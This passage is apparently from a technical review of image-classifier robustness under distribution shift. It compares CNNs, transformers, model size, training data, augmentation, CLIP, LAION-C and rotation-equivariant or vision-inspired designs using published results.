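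They trained four designs at three sizes each: a CNN, a ResNet, a ViT and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only fully connected layers. They say the families are not matched in capacity, but their largest versions have almost the same number of parameters. The table adds two calculated columns for each network, its accuracy on the last training year and the share of its accuracy above the 50% guessing level that it kept on later years.

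| Network | Parameters (M) | Last training year (%) | Later years (%) | Loss (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 2.1 | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 68% |
| ResNet | 2.1 | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 65% |
| MLP | 2.1 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 65% |
| ViT | 2.2 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 56% |

Holzinger and Colletti emphasize how many points of accuracy each network lost. They conclude that strong inductive biases lead a network to learn features specific to its period, which then go out of date fastest. But a network with 68% accuracy can lose only 18 points before it reaches chance, while one with 93% can lose 43. As a share of the points it could lose, the CNN lost the least of the four. It was also the most accurate on later years, which is what a user would care about.

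Architecture mattered far more than size on this dataset. The smallest CNN, with 94,000 parameters, scored 74.7% on later years, 14 points more than a ViT with over twenty times as many parameters. Enlarging the CNN to 2.1 million parameters added 4.3 points, while the largest ViT did worse than the smallest. Part of the ViT's deficit may come from training, since transformers need strong augmentation to avoid overfitting on small datasets, and all the image networks used the same optimiser. Strength of inductive bias does not fully explain the ranking, because the MLP has no built-in spatial assumptions and still beat the ViT by 12 points.

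Locality and weight sharing probably help a great deal with tens of thousands of training images and much less with a million or more. At the larger scale, a network can do without some locality and may even handle corrupted images better as a result. This is an inference from separate experiments, because no study here varied both the amount of data and the shift while keeping the training recipe fixed.

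### Differences at a fixed size and recipe

Wang and colleagues' smaller networks come closest to isolating the effect of architecture, since they share data, training recipe and approximate compute. Among them, ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small differ by 8.4 points on ImageNet-C, while the CNNs alone differ by 10.3 points, from 51.2 for ResNet-50 to 40.9 for the best redesigned network. Whether a network is a CNN or a transformer is therefore less informative about its robustness than how its first layer samples the image, how wide its filters are and where its normalisation steps lie.

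Differences in clean accuracy don't explain this spread. One of the original depthwise ResNets scored 79.7% on clean images and 50.1 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, while the best redesigned CNN scored 79.2% and 40.9. The redesign also helped more than a large increase in size, since a ResNet-200 with over three times the compute scored 42.2 on ImageNet-C.

These differences are largest on corrupted and stylised images. In the comparison by Pinto and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B differ by 0.7 points on ImageNetV2, whose photographs resemble the training set, which is about the same gap as on the original validation set. For noisy pictures, there is good reason to choose DeiT-Small, a transformer, over ResNet-50. The evidence slightly favours ConvNeXt, a CNN, over a Swin of the same size.

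## The view that accuracy, data and training matter most

Researchers who put accuracy, data and training first think a larger network or a better design helps under distribution shift mainly by raising clean accuracy. If so, knowing a model's parameter count or architecture adds little once its clean accuracy is known. These researchers expect most comparisons to turn out like the one between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B on ImageNetV2, where the gap under shift was about the same as the gap in clean accuracy. When a model does much better under shift than its clean accuracy predicts, they look for the reason in its training data or recipe.

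### A line through very different models

Taori and colleagues began with 78 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, trained without techniques aimed specifically at robustness. They plotted each model's clean accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test and fitted a straight line. On ImageNetV2, the line accounts for practically all the variation between models (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The r² is 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on one set of video frames, and 0.83 on another set whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

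The axes of these plots are not ordinary percentages. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentages has to fail somewhere near the top. Taori and colleagues therefore used the logit of each accuracy p:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, 50% is at 0, 90% at 2.2 and 99% at 4.6, so a percentage point of accuracy takes up much more space near 100% than near 50%.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used a similar transformation, the probit, written Φ⁻¹(p). A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. They trained over 3,000 models, many on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

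| Training images | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
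| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | A new hospital | 0.40 |

The CIFAR-10 models include methods that are not neural networks, such as random forests and nearest neighbours (which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures). These methods have no locality or weight sharing, yet they lie on the same line as the CNNs. Miller and colleagues also varied a ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers, its learning rate and other settings, the length of its training and the number of training pictures. Each change moved the models only along the line, with an R² of 0.99. This is strong evidence for the accuracy view on CIFAR-10.2, because the experimenters changed the size themselves instead of relying on a collection of downloaded models.

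Older theory had not predicted such a regular pattern. It limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, depending on how different the two sets of images are. Within that limit, two equally accurate models could do very differently under shift.

### Reading a model's distance from the line

EfficientNet-L2 is a large CNN whose training used 300 million extra images from Google's JFT collection. Its clean accuracy is 88.3%. For a model that accurate, the line of Taori and colleagues predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%. Its effective robustness is therefore

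80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points

The extra data recovered about an eighth of the expected loss. People label the two sets about equally well, so a model with human-like robustness would have lost almost no accuracy.

Small distances like this depend on how the line is fitted. The earlier fit by Recht and colleagues, which used ordinary percentages, predicts 1.11 × 88.3 − 20.2 = 77.8% for the same model, which would make its effective robustness 3.0 points. Taori and colleagues also used a version of the test saved with the original's image compression settings, which may explain part of the difference. An effective robustness of a point or two is therefore weak evidence on its own when a model is more accurate than most models in the fit.

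### Why the points might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line has to appear. Suppose an image is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The images of one class scatter around a point μ and those of the other around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary between them. If θ is the direction at right angles to the boundary, with length 1, the classifier's accuracy satisfies

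Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

Now let the shift multiply μ by α, push it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. Equally accurate classifiers differ only in the last term, which depends on how far θ happens to point along Δ. Two unrelated directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.003 when d is 100,000, so the term is nearly zero and all classifiers fall on one line.

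With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 80% on clean images scores 72.2% under shift, one that scores 90% falls to 81.5%, and one that scores 95% falls to 87.5%. Accuracy falls by 7.8, 8.5 and 7.5 points respectively, but all three classifiers have an effective robustness of zero.

The same equation shows how a classifier could leave the line. If its training data contained information about the direction Δ, θ might become related to Δ, and the last term could become large. Pretraining on images that resemble the shifted test set is an obvious way to provide that information. A design suited to the particular shift could have the same effect, but the equation gives no reason to expect this from a generally better design. Real photographs don't form two round clouds of points, so the theoretical model explains how a line could arise but doesn't prove that this is why it does.

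### Noise, hospitals and misleading features

The weak result for Gaussian noise also fits the model. The line requires the shifted images to vary in the same pattern as the originals, though the overall amount of variation can differ. Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. Plain pixel noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, so it obscures the fine differences first, and classifiers that rely on those lose the most accuracy. When Miller and colleagues tested this using noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

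Accuracy under most corruptions follows the line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and the group could not explain why. Even so, clean accuracy sometimes leaves a good deal of the variation in accuracy on corrupted images unexplained, as the matched CNNs and transformers showed.

On Camelyon17, a model's clean accuracy was a poor guide to its accuracy at a new hospital, and a change in training mattered more. Models that classified 95% of the tissue correctly at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not strengthen the relation (R² = 0.39), so random variation between runs does not fully explain the scatter. Pretraining on ImageNet weakened the relation further. Altering the colours of the training images to imitate differences in how hospitals stain and scan slides raised R² to 0.77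 and improved accuracy at the new hospital.

The test itself may be part of the problem, because its 85,054 patches of tissue come from only ten slides in one hospital and so provide much less information than 85,054 independent pictures would. When Miller and colleagues built a test of 10,000 pictures from altered copies of a handful of CIFAR originals, the linear trend broke down there too.

Models with higher clean accuracy can even do worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data and nuisance features (details with no real bearing on the label) are together enough to cause this reversal. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift that depends on the noise and these features. The reversal can also occur when a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, outweighs the features that matter.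 For a buyer with noisy labels or a known shortcut, clean accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to the better model.

### More parameters or different training

Taori and colleagues published scores for individual models, which allow a direct comparison of size, data and augmentation. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet. The corruption column gives average accuracy over many artificial corruptions, so higher is better. The parameter counts are approximate.

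| Network and training | Parameters (M) | Clean accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 69.8 | +0.46 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1 | −0.77 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 78.3 | +0.27 | 47.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, narrow | 89 | 79.3 | −0.34 | 49.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, narrow, Instagram | 89 | 82.7 | +1.59 | 60.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, wide, Instagram | 829 | 85.4 | +1.26 | 65.5 |
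| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 26 | 75.8 | −0.08 | 58.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, narrow, strong augmentation | 89 | 79.9 | +0.25 | 65.6 |

Adding parameters raises accuracy on clean and corrupted images, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts, shows no trend with size. Among the Instagram models, which share a training set of a billion images, a ninefold increase in size leaves effective robustness at about 1.5 points or slightly lower. Changing the training data for the same narrow ResNeXt-101 raises it by 1.9 points.

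Not all training data improves effective robustness. A ResNet-101 that Google trained on 300 million JFT images has an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. Five BiT models pretrained on ImageNet-21K range from −0.31 to −1.35, while a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has +2.09. Taori and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on subsets of ImageNet, with as few as one in 32 of the images or 125 of the classes. Accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change, so adding more images of the same kind is apparently not enough to improve it.

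Augmentation has a much larger effect on corrupted images. The strongly augmented models in the table combine two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-R, applies synthetic transformations to the training pictures. The two methods raise the ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by 16.7 points, while replacing it with a ResNet-152, which has over twice as many parameters, raises accuracy by only 6.2 points. The augmented ResNet-50 is also more accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary narrow ResNeXt-101, which is more than three times its size and 3.5 points more accurate on clean images.

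Larger networks are still more robust when augmentation is used. The augmented ResNeXt-101 scores 7.3 points higher on corruptions than the augmented ResNet-50, and matches the 829-million-parameter network trained on a billion Instagram images. Augmentation can therefore improve robustness to noise and blur as much as a far larger network and dataset, but combining it with a larger network works best. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise conclude, contrary to earlier work, that both larger models and augmentation can help on real shifts.

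These gains often do not carry over to other test sets. Across the models with special training or extra data, robustness to corruptions has a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with effective robustness on ObjectNet. The correlations are higher for the two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. For example, an EfficientNet-B8 trained only on ImageNet, with deliberately perturbed images added, has the same clean accuracy as the wide Instagram model (85.4%) and about a tenth of its parameters. It scores 6.3 points higher on corruptions but has less effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.51 compared with 1.26.

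ImageNet-R lies in between. Taori and colleagues found that combining DeepAugment and AugMix gives 11.2 points of effective robustness there, while some models trained on extra data reach 29.1. Hendrycks and colleagues found that some methods consistently help when the texture or fine detail of the images changes, but not when the photographs come from a different part of the world. None of the methods they tested helped on every shift.

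### CLIP's distance from the line

The CLIP models are the most striking exceptions to the line. Their developers trained them to match 400 million web images with their accompanying text. To classify a picture, a CLIP model compares it with a short caption for each class and picks the best match, so it needs no ImageNet training. Miller and colleagues added two CLIP models to the ImageNet plots. Both had about 60% clean accuracy and lay clearly above the line on all seven natural shifts tested. One is a ResNet-50 and the other a vision transformer, so attention cannot be the main reason they lie above the line.

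CLIP is trained on more images than an ordinary classifier, and they come from a different source. Its labels are sentences, and its contrastive loss rewards the network for telling the right caption from wrong ones. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests these factors separately. It rules out the number of images, the language and the loss as explanations for the large gains. Switching the training images from ImageNet to YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially. The paper concludes that CLIP's robustness is "dominated by the choice of the training distribution", although captions remain an easy way to assemble such a dataset.

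If that is right, an ordinary classifier trained on well-chosen images should be able to catch up. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), a standard ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled images came close to the robustness of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. The two networks have similar designs, and the CLIP model had over 160 times as many images, so most of CLIP's advantage must be achievable without a special architecture or such a large dataset. The researchers still consider the exact cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

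Some of CLIP's advantage may come from not having been trained on ImageNet. A model trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that help more on ImageNet's validation set than on a new test, which lowers its score under shift relative to its clean score. Miller and colleagues tested this idea by applying ImageNet classifiers directly to CIFAR-10, whose classes ImageNet also covers. Like CLIP, these models had been trained on neither the original CIFAR-10 images nor the new ones. Their results fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both tests. ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 returned to the usual line. Miller and colleagues also mention concurrent work in which models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning.

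Web training doesn't help with every kind of picture either. A classifier built on CLIP's features stayed close to the usual line for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest this may be because the web contains far more pictures of the objects in CIFAR-10 than of land seen from above.

### Tests that web-trained models have already seen

Like the models trained on Instagram, CLIP may have seen many renditions of the kind in ImageNet-R during training. Its high effective robustness would then reflect familiarity with such images rather than an ability to cope with unfamiliar ones.

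*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained a program to tell natural photographs from renditions and ran it on LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions. The program found 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, over 500 times as many renditions as ImageNet-R contains. CLIP models trained only on the natural photographs did significantly worse on renditions. The paper attributes CLIP's original success on renditions to domain contamination, meaning that the training set contained images of the same type as the test images, even after duplicates were removed.

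Web training can teach models to generalise to styles they have not seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes CLIP models trained on several controlled mixtures of images. Models trained on many styles, excluding the one used for testing, did better on that style than models trained on mostly natural images. Sketches and cartoons in the training set can therefore help a model classify paintings, even if it has never seen one. Contamination and real generalisation both contribute to ImageNet-R scores, and the scores alone cannot separate the two effects.

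Corruptions have the same problem, since blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common online. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) responded with six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One replaces the image with a mosaic of small tiles cut from other pictures. The others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, redraw it in bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths, and the classifier chooses among 16 broad categories such as bird, boat and chair.

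The group gives three reasons to think LAION-C's distortions are less familiar than those of ImageNet-C. They could easily find LAION pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. On a standard measure of the difference between two image collections, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION, and LAION-C is about 70. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C, but this is the weakest reason, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object.

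Fine-tuning on the distortions showed that most of the test is solvable. One large ViT's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers. Without this fine-tuning, the best model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, while the best of 19 human observers averaged 55.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that models outperform people on the stickers partly by using the background that remains visible. If so, a high score is evidence that a model is accurate under an unfamiliar distortion, but not necessarily that it recognises the object.

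### Clean accuracy on unfamiliar distortions

LAION-C is a good test of the accuracy view because it removes much of the advantage of training on similar images. The LAION-C paper gives clean accuracy for 16 classifiers, ranging from 77% to 90%, and the rank correlation between clean accuracy and LAION-C score is +0.96. Clean accuracy predicts the ranking much less well among models with similar clean accuracy. The table lists five of the 16, with approximate parameter counts.

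| Network and pretraining | Parameters (M) | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CLIP on LAION | 88 | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| BEiT-v2-B/16 | 87 | 85.6 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K | 87 | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP on LAION | 89 | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP on LAION | 846 | 88.6 | 54.8 |

The first three networks are transformers of nearly equal size and clean accuracy, yet their scores differ by up to 10.7 points. The one with web pretraining does worst, which would be expected if web images help mostly with distortions that occur on the web. But it also has larger patches, which were associated with lower robustness in the ViTs compared earlier.

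BEiT-v2, which learns partly by filling in hidden parts of images, has the same patch size as the ViT-B/16, so the comparison between those two is cleaner. BEiT-v2 scores 34.6% on the stickers and the ViT-B/16 scores 17.6%. On the geometric shapes, BEiT-v2 scores 11.4% and the ViT-B/16 scores 42.4%. Two networks with very similar designs can therefore fail on quite different distortions. The most likely cause is their training, and the difference cannot be predicted from clean accuracy or parameter count.

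### Gaps that remain at equal accuracy

Those who think architecture matters can point out that none of the 204 models in the study by Taori and colleagues is a vision transformer. The study's finding that architecture adds little beyond clean accuracy therefore comes from comparing CNNs with other CNNs. In the matched comparison by Bai and colleagues, DeiT-Small remained a few points ahead of ResNet-50 on corrupted images. Clean accuracy and data cannot explain that gap, but the training recipe might explain some of it, since no one can try every recipe.

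This result is compatible with the accuracy view if the view is limited to shifts like ImageNetV2, where CNNs and transformers of equal clean accuracy do about equally well. The view holds less well for corruptions, because clean accuracy predicts robustness to them less closely, and both architecture and augmentation can move a model several points off the trend line between clean and corrupted accuracy.

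Defenders of size also reply that the effects of data and size depend on each other. In the grid of Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, the larger network gained much more from extra images than the smaller one did. If only a large network can use the extra data, it would be a mistake to attribute the gain to data alone. The two ConvNeXts in the LAION-C table are consistent with this argument. Both began with CLIP training on LAION, and the larger one is only one point more accurate on clean images but 12.5 points more accurate on the distortions. Their later fine-tuning differed, so size may not explain the whole gap, but a one-point lead in clean accuracy is unlikely to explain it either.

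For a buyer comparing finished models, clean accuracy is the most useful single number, and the training data is the next most useful thing to know. A designer with a fixed dataset may be able to raise clean accuracy only by changing the model's size, architecture or training recipe.

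## Small networks with built-in constraints or pruned weights

Designers can make a network more robust without enlarging it by adding a constraint that stops it from responding to a kind of image change that doesn't affect the label. Such constraints often reduce the number of weights, as weight sharing did for the convolutional layer. Designers can also train a large network and then delete most of its weights while keeping its architecture. If a small network made in either way performs better under a distribution shift than a large, unrestricted one, then robustness to that shift does not require a large network.

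### One filter in four orientations

A 3 by 3 filter with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right detects vertical edges. Its output is high where a dark area meets a bright one to its right. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees makes the edge horizontal, so the positive and negative terms cancel and the output is zero. To detect the edge in both pictures, an ordinary CNN has to learn another filter, with nine more weights.

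*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) introduced layers that avoid this duplication. They apply the same nine weights in several orientations, for example at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and produce one output map for each. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, the four maps turn with it and trade places, but the values in them stay the same. A layer whose output changes in such a predictable way is equivariant to the rotation. In symbols, a function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

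f(g·x) = ρ(g) f(x)

where g·x is the transformed picture and ρ(g) is the matching rearrangement of the output. If ρ(g) leaves the output as it was, f is invariant. A classifier needs invariance only at the end, where it can average over all positions and orientations and so give a picture the same label at any of the four angles. Ordinary convolution is already equivariant to shifts in position, so rotation equivariance extends an inductive bias that CNNs have.

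The equivariant networks in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) clearly beat an ordinary WideResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, on upright CIFAR pictures, even though the paper acknowledges that natural images are typically not symmetric under rotation of the whole picture. One of these networks had about as many channels as the WideResNet and needed no more arithmetic. Sharing weights across orientations probably helps because edges and corners occur at all angles even in upright photographs.

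### Ring-shaped filters on ImageNet

A stricter constraint makes each filter look the same from every angle. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GMR-Conv*, built filters whose weights depend only on the distance r from the centre:

K(r) = w₁G₁(r) + w₂G₂(r) + … + wₙGₙ(r)

Here wᵢ is the learned weight of ring i, and Gᵢ is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at that ring's radius. An ordinary 9 by 9 filter has 81 weights. By default, a ring filter of the same width has five, fewer than an ordinary 3 by 3 filter. (The network also learns how wide the rings are, but all the filters in a layer share those widths.)

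The bell curves smooth the rings' edges, because on a square pixel grid a sharp-edged ring covers different pixels when it is turned by 45 degrees. Setting the corners of each filter to zero also makes it rounder. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 with ring filters scored 66.2% with neither measure, 72.7% with the corners set to zero, and 75.8% with learned smoothing as well.

A drawback of this constraint is that a ring filter gives the same output for a vertical edge through its centre as for a horizontal one. A network that gives each picture the same label at every rotation cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

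For the ImageNet comparison, Du and colleagues trained four versions of ResNet-50 without rotated images. They then rotated the validation images in steps of 10 degrees and averaged accuracy over all 36 angles.

| Network | Parameters (M) | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) | Mirrored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 74.20 | 28.41 | 57.24 |
| Equivariant, fixed set of angles | 26.1 | 73.45 | 42.39 | 70.49 |
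| Small rings without smoothing | 18.0 | 63.50 | 53.81 | 62.94 |
| GMR-Conv rings | 18.1 | 73.09 | 69.68 | 73.09 |

A smaller, more constrained network can be much more accurate on rotated pictures than a larger, freer one. The GMR-Conv network has 71% of the ordinary ResNet-50's parameters, and is 1.1 points less accurate on upright pictures but 41 points more accurate on rotated ones. Its scores on mirrored and upright pictures are identical because its filters are built from rings, and a ring is its own mirror image.

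The smaller parameter count does not explain the result, because the network with unsmoothed rings is just as small yet trails the GMR-Conv network by 16 points on rotated pictures and almost 10 on upright ones. The larger equivariant network trails the GMR-Conv network by 27 points on rotated pictures, and the group notes that such designs do poorly at angles between the ones built into them.

A network with fewer parameters can need more memory to train. A GMR-Conv version of ResNet-18 has 3.9 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for the ordinary network, but training it on tissue images took 6.2 GB of memory instead of 3.4 GB. A ResNet-18 made equivariant with rotated copies of its filters has 11.2 million parameters and took 22.8 GB.

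The reduction in parameters is larger for three-dimensional objects, where a filter is a cube of weights. On a dataset of ten object types, a GMR-Conv network with 0.17 million parameters scored 90.5% on upright objects and 65.4% on rotated ones. A conventional network with 2.02 million parameters scored 92.3% on upright objects and 42.0% on rotated ones.

*On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) reports invariant networks that are typically two to three times smaller than their equivariant counterparts and mostly as accurate or better, including on satellite images. The labels they predict also change less when an image is rotated. On Galaxy Zoo, a collection of telescope images, they were consistent under rotation but no more accurate.

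### Building in rotation or training on it

The ordinary ResNet-50 in the ImageNet comparison was not trained on rotated images. Du and colleagues tested the effect of such training on smaller datasets by training ResNet-18s with and without randomly rotated images. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and for NCT-CRC, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue.

| Network | Rotations in training | CIFAR-10 upright (%) | CIFAR-10 rotated (%) | NCT-CRC upright (%) | NCT-CRC rotated (%) |
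|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | no | 87.7 | 38.4 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | yes | 87.5 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| GMR-Conv ResNet-18 | no | 88.9 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| GMR-Conv ResNet-18 | yes | 87.4 | 86.7 | 95.2 | 94.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network trained on rotated images scored 10 points higher than the constrained network trained without them. When both were trained on rotated images, they scored nearly the same, although the constrained network had about a third as many parameters. The ImageNet comparison did not include a ResNet-50 trained on rotated images, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that such a network would close much of the 41-point gap.

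Tissue on a slide has no right way up, so a network loses no useful information by ignoring orientation. On the tissue images, the constrained network, trained without rotations, beat the ordinary network trained with them by 3 points on rotated images and 3.6 points on unrotated ones. On two sets of satellite images and another set of tissue images, the two networks scored within a point of each other on rotated images.

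The constrained network's 13-point loss on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures shows a limit of the approach. Turning a square picture by 45 degrees also cuts off its corners and fills the gaps with black. Ring filters do not make the network insensitive to this change, and Du and colleagues attribute part of the loss to it. Training on rotated pictures exposes the network to the black corners as well as the rotation.

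### Symmetry and corrupted images

Rotation equivariance does not limit how much fog, blur or noise can change a network's output, so any benefit against them would have to be indirect.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, compared a plain CNN with four designs that contain rotation-equivariant layers, some of them with scale-equivariant layers too. They used CIFAR-10-C, but their table does not measure ordinary robustness to corruption, because it also varies the strength of an adversarial perturbation. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on this dataset, and most of the scores are lower than that. At the smallest perturbation, the averages over 19 corruptions were:

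| Design | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 7.28 |
| Ordinary and rotation-equivariant branches side by side | 13.59 |
| Rotation-equivariant layer followed by ordinary layers | 2.76 |
| Ordinary, rotation and scale branches, outputs joined | 2.95 |
| Ordinary, rotation and scale branches, outputs summed with learned weights | 3.01 |

The design with one extra branch beat the plain CNN on all 19 corruptions, while the other three did worse than the plain CNN on all 19. The design that joins the rotation and scale branches had performed best of the five under attacks on uncorrupted images, but that success did not carry over to corrupted ones. The group gives no parameter counts, but the winning design probably isn't smaller than the plain CNN, because it adds a branch to the plain CNN's first layer.

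In the same paper, Wang, Uddin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect robustness from equivariance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a rotation-equivariant network's margin (the difference between the predicted class's score and another class's) is equally sensitive to small changes in a picture and in its rotated copies. This makes the network equally robust at every angle, but not necessarily very robust at any of them. They also argue that equivariance makes the network less sensitive along the directions in which rotation changes a picture, but leaves it susceptible in others.

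Their most constrained network, which has ten rotation-equivariant layers, suggests that the benefit can extend further. It scored 65.0% on CIFAR-10 under a repeated attack with the smallest perturbation, compared with 67.0% for an adversarially trained CNN. This is a good result for a network that had seen no attacked images, but the group reports it only for uncorrupted images.

In *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (2023), an equivariant model was more accurate than an invariant one on every ImageNet-C corruption, a result the paper describes as surprising. However, the model's equivariance appears to come from its training objective rather than the layout of its layers, so the result provides little evidence about architectural constraints.

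### Filters modelled on primate vision

Another set of constraints imitates the early stages of primate vision. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNets in 2020. These networks replace the first layer of a CNN with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. The model has three parts:

- Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges. Their orientations, stripe widths and sizes follow measurements of cells in primates, and training does not change them.
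- Nonlinearities that imitate two types of V1 cell. Of the 512 channels, half imitate simple cells, which are sensitive to the exact position of the stripes. The others imitate complex cells, which are much less so.
- Random noise that imitates the variability of neurons.

This front end constrains the network without making it smaller, so VOneNets can test the effect of constraint but not of small size. ResNet-18's first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights, or 9,408 of its roughly 11 million parameters. The VOneNet version needs a trainable layer to reduce the 512 fixed channels to the 64 that the rest of the network takes, and this layer has at least 512 × 64 = 32,768 weights.

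Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, put a model of earlier processing in front of the V1 model. They call the result an EVNet. The new stage imitates the retina and the relay between the retina and the cortex. It first adapts to the local light level:

adapted value = (pixel value − local average) / local average

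A pixel of 60 in surroundings that average 50 becomes 0.2, because it is 20% brighter than that average. If the light doubles, the values become 120 and 100, and the result is still 0.2. Next, fixed filters compare a small central area with its surroundings. In one of the two pathways, the stage also divides the filters' output by a measure of local contrast.

The group trained each network four times on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes. They left out the random noise, so the gains come from the filters and nonlinearities. The table averages their published accuracies by type of corruption. It omits brightness and contrast because those columns seem to have been mislabelled. The lowest accuracy appears under brightness, which is normally a mild corruption.

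| Network | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Snow, frost and fog (%) | Elastic, pixelation and JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.0 | 21.5 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| with V1 model | 57.4 | 25.3 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 34.6 |
| with both stages (EVNet) | 55.7 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| VGG-16 | 45.1 | 19.6 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 23.1 |
| with V1 model | 43.1 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 24.1 |
| with both stages (EVNet) | 43.6 | 22.8 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 27.6 |

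With both stages, accuracy rises by 2 to 5 percentage points for every type of corruption. Piper and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 18.1% for ResNet-18 and 20.7% for VGG-16, which sound larger. The improved ResNet-18 still mislabels almost three quarters of the noisy pictures.

The front ends also lower clean accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points. With VGG-16, the V1 model alone lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on frost and 0.9 on elastic distortion. Accuracy is also slightly lower on glass blur and fog, but those differences are within the variation between training runs. The V1 model's benefit therefore depends heavily on the CNN behind it.

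The gains are evidence that a constraint can help against shifts it does not directly encode. Light adaptation makes the network less sensitive to lighting and has no obvious connection to pixelation, yet the EVNet version of ResNet-18 gains 7.6 points on pixelated images. The filters may help by discarding some of the fine detail that corruptions disturb, but the group did not test the new stage's components separately.

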